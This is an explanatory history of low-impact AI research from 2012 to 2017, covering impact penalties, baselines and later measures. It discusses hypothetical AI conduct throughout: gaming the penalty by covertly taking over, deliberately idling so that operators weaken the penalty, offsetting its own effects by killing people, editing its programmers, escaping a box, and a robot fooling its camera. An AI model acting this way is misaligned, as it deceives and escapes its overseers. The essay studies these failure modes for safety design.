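# The origins of low-impact AI: Stuart Armstrong's proposals and MIRI's research problems, 2012–2017

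## Why researchers wanted an AI that changes little

Low-impact AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that pursues its goal while changing little else of importance in the world. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out most of the early proposals between 2012 and 2017, at first under the name "reduced impact". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, adopted it as one of its open research problems. The work was theoretical, consisting of definitions, thought experiments and objections about machines much more powerful than any that existed then.

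### Harmless goals and powerful systems

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with three goals that sound innocent: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue them roughly as its designers expect, by improving a factory, sorting messages, or looking for compounds that attack tumour cells. A very powerful AI has more ways to succeed. It could seize the Earth's resources to make paperclips and then colonise the other planets to make more, stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

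This literature models a goal as a utility function, which gives a score to every way the world might turn out. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong writes it as a map u from the set of all possible worlds to the real numbers. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score, meaning the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If u counts paperclips, a forest or a city matters to the maximiser only as far as it affects the number of paperclips. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. He says that when a system optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. He adds that people may care a great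 deal about one of those other variables.

The obvious fix is to add the missing conditions to the goal, so that the AI must cure the cancer without killing anyone or causing a death by accident. But a stronger AI can affect more of what people care about, so the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a list that soon grows to include imprisonment, lost happiness and lost free will. The "Friendly AI" approach, for which they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, is to try to specify the conditions in as much detail as possible. Other researchers hope that an AI can learn them from feedback. A low-impact AI would not need the list, because if it makes only small changes, its designers don't have to know in advance which large changes would be bad. It would make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells, and otherwise do nothing disruptive.

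Arbital's *Low impact*, a page on the explanatory website where MIRI set out many of its problems, gives another reason to distrust a blacklist of things the AI must not touch. The list covers only the dangers people thought of when they wrote it. If the AI later gains the ability to affect something new, the list has no entry for it.

Armstrong's reasons, when he first proposed the idea in early 2012, were more practical. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that low impact would give people time to correct errors and perfect their security systems, and perhaps even a way to get from an unfriendly first design to a friendly AI. He compared facing a superintelligent AI with playing chess against Deep Blue, where he could predict little about the course of the game but knew he would lose. The most important fact to know about such an AI is its goal,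 since the name of the next American president makes no difference if the AI is going to tile the universe with little smiley faces.

Armstrong then reasoned in the other direction. If an AI has low impact, its motivation is not particularly important, and a world without the AI would look much like the world with it. He could therefore try to measure impact by comparing those two worlds. Designers could also get a low-impact AI's goal wrong without causing serious harm.

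The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Armstrong's colleague at Oxford, called the same idea "domesticity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 14* summarises domesticity as goals that limit the range of things the AI wants to interfere with. Bostrom presents it alongside direct specification, the attempt to work out what people value and code it into the machine.

### "Just" paint the cars pink

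MIRI became interested in low impact because it hoped the first artificial general intelligence would be a Task AGI, which carries out limited tasks set by its users. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* contrasts this with what Bostrom calls a Sovereign, an AI that plans for the long term and directs itself. Because a Task AGI's tasks are limited, it can ask its users when an instruction is ambiguous, needs only a limited amount of time, space and effort, and does not have to be as powerful as possible. If the users pick a valuable enough task, finding a safe way to do it may be easier than writing down all of human value.

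The running example is an order to just paint all the cars on Earth pink, and the difficult part is "just". The AI should not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper. Nor should it use nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is done. Using white paint is a misunderstanding of the task, and low impact would not obviously help with it. Low impact is meant to prevent side effects like those of the nanomachines, which do paint the cars but then keep replicating.

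MIRI hoped that "big impact" would prove a simpler idea than "bad impact". Which changes are bad depends on everything people value, which is intricate and easy to get slightly wrong. The size of a change might be much simpler to specify. An AI that avoided all big changes, or checked each of them with its users, would also avoid the big bad ones. Nobody had managed to state a simple core for the idea, but if there is one, researchers might find a compact definition, or an AI might learn the idea from a manageable amount of training. The Arbital page on low impact describes relying on training without a definition as the much more nerve-racking option.

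One commenter, replying under the Arbital list, argued that the problem didn't need separate treatment. People should reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from the rejections. The commenter wrote that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning, and that it is an empirical question which parts of the problem are hard to learn. The response was that the evidence might arrive too late. A toy system might appear to have learned the concept perfectly because the test problems were just like the training problems, and its errors would show only in a system powerful enough to do damage.

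The same discussion included an example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn and her colleagues. They had trained a robot to recognise when a block had been put into a slot, and then to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. The team apparently fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints. The learned goal was wrong, but it was easy to correct because anyone in the room could see where the block was.

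MIRI treated low impact as a form of error tolerance, a term that Taylor and colleagues take from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Value specification means getting the intended goal into the AI's objective, while error tolerance means avoiding large side effects and bad incentives even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would be content if it rented computers for a broad search, but alarmed if it harmed the biosphere by covering the planet in robotic laboratories. A low-impact AI could leave the biosphere alone without having a correct account of why it matters. They admit that the line between the two kinds of work is blurry, since people also value being protected from their own programmers' mistakes.

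### The template

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, an ordinary utility function for the task. R is the penalty, a number that grows with the AI's impact on the world, measured against a baseline in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The weight μ sets how much goal achievement is needed to offset one unit of impact. The AI is still a maximiser, but it maximises U instead of u. Armstrong and Levinstein count it as an advantage that people can understand the design, because u can be simple and the purpose of R is clear. The AI has to calculate R from its own probability estimates, so R does not score worlds directly as a utility function does.

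The active goal, u, must have an upper bound. If u counted paperclips without limit, some number of paperclips would outweigh any penalty for taking over a planet, and a powerful AI might well find a way to make that many. Armstrong's 2012 example therefore stops counting at a thousand paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach. Otherwise, the AI would still have a lot to gain from drastic measures.

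R needs no such bound, because the AI can always do nothing. A commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that if u lies between 0 and 1 and inaction carries no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The commenter was replying to Yudkowsky, who had objected that an AI given a huge penalty to minimise would obviously exert a great deal of power. The reply works only if seizing power reliably incurs a penalty above 1 and some useful plan incurs a penalty below 1, as the commenter more or less conceded.

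An unlimited penalty can also keep an AI from ever getting to its task. The Arbital page on low impact describes a proposal in which the penalty was a fraction whose denominator came very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. So the penalty R may grow without limit, but as scenarios get worse, it must not grow faster than their probability falls.

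### Choosing the weight

The value of μ now matters a great deal. In a February 2013 post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong sorted a paperclip-making AI's options into three. It can do nothing, with u and R both zero. It can build a paperclip or two and do little else, with u close to 1 and R close to 0. Or it can optimise the universe, with u very close to 1 and R, he hoped, very high. Optimising the universe still scores slightly higher on u than building a paperclip or two, because an AI in control of everything can be surer that the paperclip exists.

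Suppose the modest plan has u = 0.99 and R = 1, and the drastic plan has u = 1 and R = 1,000. The modest plan beats inaction when the weight μ is below 0.99, and it beats the drastic plan when μ is above about 0.00001, so a wide range of weights is safe. Now suppose the modest plan also disturbs the world a great deal, with R = 995. The AI will not choose it at any weight. It does nothing if μ is above 0.001 and takes the drastic plan if μ is below 0.001. With these three options, a safe range exists only if the modest plan achieves more of the goal per unit of impact than the drastic plan does.

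Armstrong and Levinstein took seriously the possibility that the mere fact that an AI had done something might make the news and then affect AI development, economic policy, and even philosophy. If the AI can predict these effects, every useful action may carry a large impact penalty, R.

Commenters on the 2013 post had already made a similar argument. They reasoned that a useful paperclip changes what people do next, so the AI might do best to build it and then very carefully take over the world so that nobody found out. A stronger penalty would make both the cover-up and the useful work less likely, while a weaker one might allow both. Armstrong answered that R includes whatever the AI itself can predict, so hiding a takeover from humans would not lower it. He also pointed out that in his example nobody watches the AI, and an explosion destroys the paperclip. These conditions protect the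 example but remove its usefulness, and he called getting useful work out of the AI the next challenge.

Even if a safe band exists, the operators do not know where it is. They could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the operators might lower μ a million times while the AI stays inactive, then skip the safe band on the next step and make the AI dangerous. Armstrong had also noted in 2013 that an AI might stay idle on purpose to get people to set the penalty too low.

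Armstrong's confidence fell over these years. In February 2013 he expected errors to be safe, because an AI cleverer than planned would foresee more of its own effects, face a larger penalty R, and do nothing. By November, in *Reduced impact AI*, he thought that most weights on the penalty would produce either a plain maximiser or "a complicated way of doing nothing", and he could not say what would happen in between. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein try to exempt the wanted effect from the penalty and keep the penalty heavy on everything else, since people can describe the effect they want much better than all the effects they fear.

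### From 2010 to 2017

Part of the low-impact method came from Armstrong's earlier paper *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An ordinary maximiser would have reason to get control of the detonator first. Armstrong showed how to adjust its utility function so that both results of a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, have the same expected value. If X sets off the explosives, the AI gains nothing by interfering. The designers need access to the utility function to do this, but they do not need to understand it. The low-impact proposals also aimed to work without that understanding, and they reused X to determine whether the AI came on at all.

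The first reduced-impact post followed in early 2012, and two more in February and November 2013. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein list "Domesticity" as a technical problem under error-tolerant designs and ask how to give an agent a safe incentive to have a low impact. They expected this to be difficult because an AI's memory is physical, so the AI cannot leave the physical world untouched. It would also have to be allowed to use its own hardware, but not to turn its motherboard into a radio. They cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which something similar happened when a genetic algorithm, set to make an oscillator, used circuit-board tracks as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The report is numbered 2014–8, but the version in circulation cites papers from 2015, so the passage may have been added later.

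In 2015, Armstrong wrote several more posts and the draft with Levinstein. According to the Arbital pages, which date from about 2016, critics had mostly shot down Armstrong's suggestions, but this was "still progress compared to staring blankly at the problem". MIRI's 2016 agenda then included a separate section on impact measures.

In the same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety problems in then-current machine learning. Taylor and colleagues report that it describes several ways to define, learn and penalise impact, and openly discusses the drawbacks of each. This work was not entirely independent. Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped Armstrong with the 2012 post, and Taylor and colleagues thank him for many of the initial ideas behind their own agenda.

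Taylor and colleagues had cited Armstrong's draft with Levinstein as *Reduced Impact Artificial Intelligences*. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2017 as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Armstrong announced it on 23 May in a one-line post, *Paper on reduced impact ideas*.

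## Measuring impact by comparing the world with and without the AI

The penalty R has to quantify how much the AI changes the world. Armstrong proposed having the AI forecast the future twice, once assuming it is switched on and once assuming it stays off, and measuring how much the two forecasts differ.

### A switch that can fail

The second forecast makes sense only if there is some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sending the signal that turns it on along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it doesn't. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, because a forecast that assumes ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X was. This gives them a baseline while leaving them almost certain that the AI will turn on.

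In the version in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" that will do the work. A random event then either delivers the code or erases it. The master has to locate this event in its model of the world, which Armstrong thought much easier than solving the problems with other definitions of what would have happened otherwise.

A failed switch may still lead to a world with the AI, because the operators will probably try again. The ¬X future then contains the same AI slightly later, so the AI's impact looks tiny however much it does. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem in a footnote and suggest adapting methods from Armstrong's other posts to deal with it.

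Arbital describes a related problem, which Armstrong noticed first. Two AIs share a task, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Each calculates that the world would have gone much the same way without it, so it counts its own impact as almost nothing, even though their combined impact is very large. An AI might even build its own backup and then count its own impact as almost nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running, because their reaction would itself be a difference between X and ¬X. They rely on the penalty, not the box, to keep the AI from acting on the world.

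### Sorting worlds into cells

The simplest method would be to compare the probability of every possible world given X with its probability given ¬X. This fails because the running AI exists in every world that is possible given X and in none that is possible given ¬X. The two forecasts therefore have no worlds in common, and by this measure a plan to make one paperclip differs from the baseline as much as a plan to conquer the Earth.

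Armstrong's remedy was coarse graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. His 2012 list included the GDP of every country, the pesticides used on strawberries and the number of lolcats viewed each minute. The 2015 list included the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables don't need to matter in themselves. The hope is that with millions or billions of them, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. The list has to exclude variables that are too directly affected by switching the AI on. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal that it was on, but a whole county's might not.

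Each combination of values makes a cell, and all the worlds in a cell count as one. If V is the list of values in a given world, Armstrong and Levinstein's first penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all the cells. The AI works out how likely each cell is with and without itself, and R is the largest gap it finds.

The variables do not need perfect definitions. The Shanghai closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the signal would still help sort worlds into cells. Commenters in 2012 objected that the AI could tamper with the sensor or with its own beliefs about the sensor. Armstrong agreed that the method would probably fail for an AI without a decent model of the world, but he still thought iron or the Earth's atmosphere was much easier to define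 than love.

A small example shows how the penalty works and how it fails. Suppose that without the AI, a single variable has a 0.95 probability of being "normal" and a 0.05 probability of being "abnormal". The penalty has weight μ = 10.

| Plan | Normal / abnormal | R | u | Score, u − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
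| Open takeover | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 |
| Takeover that holds the variable steady | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty rules out the open takeover, but the AI does best by taking over while keeping the variable where it would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it wanted. They write that coarse graining is meant to catch the AI before it becomes that powerful. Armstrong had suggested in 2012 that the penalty should be the largest deviation at any moment, so that the AI could not take over first and restore the variables afterwards.

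A longer list makes it harder for the AI to disguise its impact, since it must control every variable at once. One commenter objected, quoting the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare on the difference between a design with obviously no deficiencies and one with no obvious deficiencies. Armstrong accepted the point but thought that the lack of an obvious flaw still counted in the design's favor.

A longer list also weakens this formula. If the list has only one yes/no variable, and a takeover is certain to flip it, then R = 1 and, with μ at 10, the penalty is 10. Adding nine variables that are as unpredictable as coin tosses and unaffected by the takeover gives 1,024 cells. The forecast without the AI is spread evenly over 512 of them, and the forecast with the takeover over the other 512. Although the two forecasts never overlap, the gap in any one cell is only 1/512, so the penalty for taking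 over the world drops to about 0.02.

This is awkward because Armstrong advised putting a lot of chaotic material on the list in 2012. His post that year avoided the problem by adding up the gaps over all the cells, which in this example gives a total of 2 with or without the extra variables. Armstrong and Levinstein mention only that "softer" versions of the maximum might work as well.

### Other ways to compare the two forecasts

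Another of their measures asks how much it would matter to learn that the AI had come on. They take a large set of utility functions u′ and a large set of other facts about the world, and define

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here E is the expected score, S is any selection of the other facts, and the maximum is taken over every u′ and every S. If R is small, learning of the AI would hardly change how well someone expects things to go, whatever they care about and whatever else they know. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a set of functions that probably includes what people really value, and adding a variety of others as a precaution. The set must exclude functions that depend directly on X. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying a utility function by 1,000 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but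 makes its contribution to R 1,000 times larger.

Armstrong and Levinstein also tried to define low impact as being hard to detect. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of them remains, they probably had very little impact. For an AI, the test is whether an ideal reasoner could look at all the data in a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on, and tell whether the AI ever ran. Such a reasoner might always succeed, so they measure how much data it needs. They give it a random fraction ρ of the data and define R as the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio between the data's probabilities under X and ¬X, taken one way or the other, exceeds ten.

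A reasoner could detect an AI that had rebuilt the planet from a tiny sample, but might need to see nearly everything to detect one that had made a few paperclips. As printed, R therefore rises as impact falls, so subtracting μR would reward the AI for being conspicuous. The measure has to be inverted, for instance by using 1 − R, before it can serve as a penalty.

In his 2012 post, Armstrong also suggested ranking facts by importance. In a world without the AI, the name of the next American president matters more than the fact that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take over, the order is presumably reversed. A low-impact AI should leave the ranking unchanged. Armstrong thought this idea could be very powerful, but he had no clear way to measure the importance of a fact.

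The remaining proposals compare only the overall shape of the two forecasts, such as their averages, spread and number of peaks, and ignore what happens in each world. They assume that a powerful AI pursuing a goal would narrow the range of possible futures. But a forecast that gives two election candidates even odds has the same shape as one that gives even odds to two ways of paving over the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the AI might optimise the world for u while keeping the forecast formally similar to the baseline.

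They also cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. The event ¬X has probability one in the baseline forecast and zero in the other, so the ratio involves a division by zero and the divergence is infinite. It would be infinite for every plan, including doing nothing, so an AI could not use it to choose between plans. They suggest looking at a family of bounded alternatives called Bregman divergences but do not settle on one. The simplest of these, the sum of squared differences, would again compare only the shapes of the forecasts, because the forecasts share no worlds and it would measure only how concentrated each one is.

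### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky raised the most important objection in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He wrote that a coarse-grained measure would end with the AI deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects, the large consequences that tiny disturbances have in chaotic systems such as the weather. The AI's mere activity would push the world off its baseline course, and the penalty would give the AI a reason to force it back. Changing the weights on the variables would not prevent this.

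Christiano was also pessimistic about the proposal but did not think this objection worked. He replied that a bounded u limits the penalty worth incurring. He also described a case where the penalty should be small, in which the AI sits in an insulated box, R covers only the world outside the box for the next hour, and people sterilise the box before looking inside.

Yudkowsky replied that even a sterilised box would send out disturbances that grow over time. Christiano answered that R compares the AI's beliefs. The way the AI shuffles its electrons may decide whether a hurricane forms, but if the AI cannot predict how, it gives the hurricane the same probability in either case and R does not change. Armstrong's post had made the same distinction. It said the AI should estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract, because if it estimated the difference directly, it would know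 that some hurricane had moved even if it had no idea where.

Yudkowsky then told a story in which someone asks an oracle AI, which only answers questions, whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI says yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

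Christiano responded by modeling the hurricane as depending on whether the number of events that occur, out of a million, is odd or even. Changing any one event changes the outcome, but knowing about one event is almost useless without very good information about all the rest. Even with far fewer events, if the AI knows 1,000 of them with 99% confidence each, learning one more moves its forecast away from even odds by less than one part in a billion.

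A commenter called Wedrifid objected that the sneeze really does decide whether there is a hurricane, and that the "background probability" of one only reflects people's ignorance. That is true, but it does not answer Christiano, because R compares beliefs. Wedrifid's next example was better. Suppose that showing the program halts amounts to proving a theorem that researchers need, though they don't know it yet, for an advance in applied physics. The advance would lead to a new energy technology and then to one of three diverging outcomes. The AI can foresee all of this with the help of what it knows about psychology and economics. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show that the answer was important.

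Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and said that a single predictable butterfly effect was enough. In his own version, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI does everything it can to reunite them.

Christiano returned to the box, and proposed that people destroy everything in it after thirty minutes except a register holding the answer. They would read the register only after the hour that the AI cared about was over. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added to an AI that cared only about the next hour, had a few bits of output, and was then blown up. Christiano accepted that the scheme was just a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He had only wanted to show that butterfly effects were not the problem, and he was more sceptical than Armstrong that a low-impact AI could perform useful tasks.

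Armstrong himself answered that an AI able to predict a butterfly effect on any of the variables would do nothing. For example, it might foresee that its success would move the Dow Jones because the company that built it was about to go public. To get any work out of the AI, he wanted variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances and somewhat predictably to large ones.

Christiano seems to have been right about effects that the AI cannot predict. But Wedrifid's example still applies, because a useful answer has consequences, and a better forecaster will foresee more of them. Whether the AI then does nothing or destroys Florida depends on whether R counts the use of force. In the table above, the takeover that holds the variable steady receives no penalty, so a bounded u would not prevent it.

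### Chaotic permissiveness and stasis

By 2016 Arbital had generalized the objection into two failures. One, which it calls chaotic permissiveness, can occur with a measure that adds up how far a plan moves every atom from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Any action will eventually move all the air in the atmosphere. If every plan therefore incurs the same enormous penalty, the penalty no longer affects the choice between plans, and it would not deter the AI from deliberately causing a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning. This failure might not appear in testing, because a weaker AI with a simple model of the world would see few effects of its actions and try to keep them few. It would appear once the AI learned enough physics to see that every action has effects everywhere.

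The obvious fix is to count only foreseeable effects, as Armstrong and Christiano did. According to Arbital, this might permit the AI to release poisons as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Coarse graining partly addresses this problem, since the AI could foresee a rise in total deaths without knowing the victims. But this works only if the variables include deaths or something correlated with them.

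The other failure occurs when the penalty still distinguishes between plans and the AI works hard to reduce it. It might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it, or spread across galaxies to keep matter on its expected course. An AI that expects further tasks might build a weather-control system during the first one, so that its later actions would not disturb the weather. Arbital calls these stasis incentives. They generalize Yudkowsky's nanotechnology objection.

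### What later measures changed

According to Matthew Barnett's 2019 literature survey on LessWrong, very little published work built on Armstrong's suggestions in the five years after 2012. The next step came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it.

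If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, as in Armstrong's work, an agent rewarded for saving a vase may collect the reward and then let the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues used a "stepwise" baseline, which they credit to Alexander Turner and colleagues. It compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. Krakovna and colleagues also forecast what follows from each state, so that delayed effects count.

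Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent could reach each possible state. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In small grid-based test worlds, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all the bad incentives the team had set out to test.

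Turner's attainable utility preservation measures impact by changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals, rather than by changes in the state of the world. The agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, and for each one it calculates the best score it could achieve after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scaling factor. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) cites Armstrong and Levinstein, and the penalty resembles their measure over a large set of utility functions. But Turner uses the score the agent could achieve on each function if it tried, whereas they used the score each function would have in the future the AI expects. In the takeover that holds the variable steady, the expected scores might not change, but an agent that controls the world could achieve far more on almost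 any goal. Turner's penalty would apply to this takeover because it counts gains as well as losses. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to gain power while keeping its attainable scores constant.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept the form of Turner's penalty but replaced the attainable scores with ratings from a group of overseers. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that had deliberately been given bad aims. On the MACHIAVELLI games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. The method also sets the weight on the penalty automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. This is safer than Armstrong and Levinstein's dial only where people can recover from the harmful outcomes that cause the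 weight to rise.

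## Separating wanted effects from side effects

A measure of total change counts the benefits of a task along with the damage. An AI that cures a disease changes death rates, hospital incomes and the lives of everyone it saves, and all of this adds to the penalty R. An AI that changes nothing avoids the penalty but is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to exempt one particular large effect from the penalty while still penalizing everything else.

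### Exempting the message

*Reduced impact AI*, the November 2013 post, describes a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it. A superintelligent AI could supply the coordinates. Its answer would determine whether the planet stays habitable, which is about as large an impact as an AI could have.

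Armstrong's solution was an output channel, such as one particular wire, whose contents the penalty ignores. The AI compares the future in which it is on and sends a message O with the future in which it is off but the same O still appears on the wire. Something other than the AI must therefore be able to produce O. Armstrong imagined a noisy gas whose random fluctuations would produce a message if the AI stayed off. The gas would almost never produce the right coordinates, but the comparison only needs this to be possible, because it assumes the same coordinates are sent in both futures. The comet is destroyed in both, so R counts only the other differences between them.

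Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, pointed out a flaw. Someone who knew that the switch had failed and then saw perfect coordinates would suspect that a cosmic ray or something similar had turned the AI on, rather than that the gas had produced the coordinates. The baseline would then contain a running AI. Armstrong fixed this by specifying that in the baseline the gas itself produces the message.

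An output channel permits any effect that passes through the message, so the message itself can still be dangerous. A persuasive text or a blueprint could change the world as much as an escape. Armstrong acknowledged this and described the design as a "no back channels for action" AI more than a reduced-impact one. He suggested restricting the channel to coordinates. A commenter doubted that people could choose the right range of messages for harder problems. The AI cannot help if the range is too narrow, and it can do anything through the channel if the range is too wide. For a request like "build me a friendly AI", there may be no safe range. Armstrong also considered reducing the penalty on the channel instead of fully exempting it, but did not develop the idea.

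### Conditioning on success

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to make the message less revealing. They suggest putting a stand-in inside the box with the AI, perhaps a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, to answer if the AI stays off. A coherent answer would then be no evidence that the AI is on. But the AI could achieve the lowest impact by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which would make its answers no more useful than the stand-in's.

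To get more out of the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein condition the penalty on a successful result instead of a message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners make an announcement, A. The penalty compares the future in which the AI gave the advice and A followed with the future in which the random selector picked the winning stock and A followed. With the AI off (¬X), the chance of success is P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. An AI that forecasts well could raise it almost to 1 without any penalty. They call this a "probability pump" because it makes people more likely to get something they might have got anyway.

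This is safer than an open channel. A choice among a thousand stocks carries only about ten bits of information, and the random selector could have made the same choice. The announcement is also easier to define than getting rich. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it would be very dangerous to tell the AI to make A happen, because the AI could bring about the announcement by fraud or force. They use A only to pick out worlds without the AI in which things went well. In those worlds the announcement is almost always honest, so a fraudulent one would differ from the baseline, and R would penalise it if the chosen variables registered the fraud.

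The method permits only results that luck could plausibly have produced. A random selector will sometimes pick the best stock, but random text will practically never describe a cure for cancer. If it did, that world would be so strange that resembling it would offer little reassurance. Because the penalty takes A as given, it also fails to restrict what the AI does in futures where the stock disappoints.

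### Alice and Bob

By 2015, Armstrong felt that a special output channel was cheating, and he found a way to get a large effect without one. In his example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs aim a laser at it. Alice works out the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Each AI's goal and penalty apply only to worlds in which the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate with almost no impact. Bob can give the correct y-coordinate for the same reason. In reality both are almost certainly on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

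The penalty still applies if Alice breaks out, or hides something in its coordinate that would do harm without Bob. The method depends on dividing the task into halves that are useless separately. A commenter showed how to do this even for a yes-or-no question. The designers choose an unrelated problem that people can't solve and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI reports whether the answer to the original question matches the answer to the unrelated problem, and the other reports the answer to the unrelated problem. Either report alone is as uninformative as a coin toss, but people can combine them to answer the original question.

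Alice and Bob must not find out about each other. If they are mobile robots, Alice may see Bob working even though Alice's goal still requires it to act as though Bob were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each robot to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and call the resulting behaviour undefined.

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that Alice could instead derive general rules from the worlds without Bob, such as "don't take over the world", and follow them in the world with Bob. But the rule "if Bob is off, do nothing; if Bob is on, start a nuclear war" also has a low impact in every world without Bob. People can see that this rule is artificial, but they knew of no easy way to exclude such rules formally. They compared this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.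 Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as "green".

Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection in reply to Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper. If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the calculation to a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" x-coordinate could be dangerous, because it might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended. This is a serious problem for the output channel, where the penalty ignores everything the coordinates do. Alice's penalty does cover its coordinate's effects in worlds without Bob, so the danger in that setup comes from effects that R misses or that need both coordinates.

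Two AIs that back each other up pose the reverse problem, since each counts its own impact as almost nothing. For groups of AIs that together have a large impact, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, so that in effect it assumes it is alone. This restores the penalty for AIs that duplicate each other's work, but the same assumption lets Alice and Bob avoid a penalty. Two AIs whose actions are harmless separately but disastrous together would still go unpenalized. Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, whether or not the idea is safe.

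### The house and the cancer cure

MIRI's 2016 agenda uses a more ordinary example, building a house for a homeless family. Stripping the neighbours' houses for materials would be a side effect, while the family moving in and becoming better off would be a follow-on effect, and the reason for building the house. A penalty based on comparing forecasts with and without the AI counts both. An AI building a house for its operator might therefore get a lower penalty by keeping the operator out, since an empty house would change the operator's career or the local economy less.

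Arbital gives another example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's annual deaths where they would have been. This is offsetting, in which the AI cancels an effect of its own action to return to the baseline. Similarly, if people used a low-impact AI to reduce the chance that a later, unfriendly AI destroys everything, the low-impact AI might act to raise that chance again.

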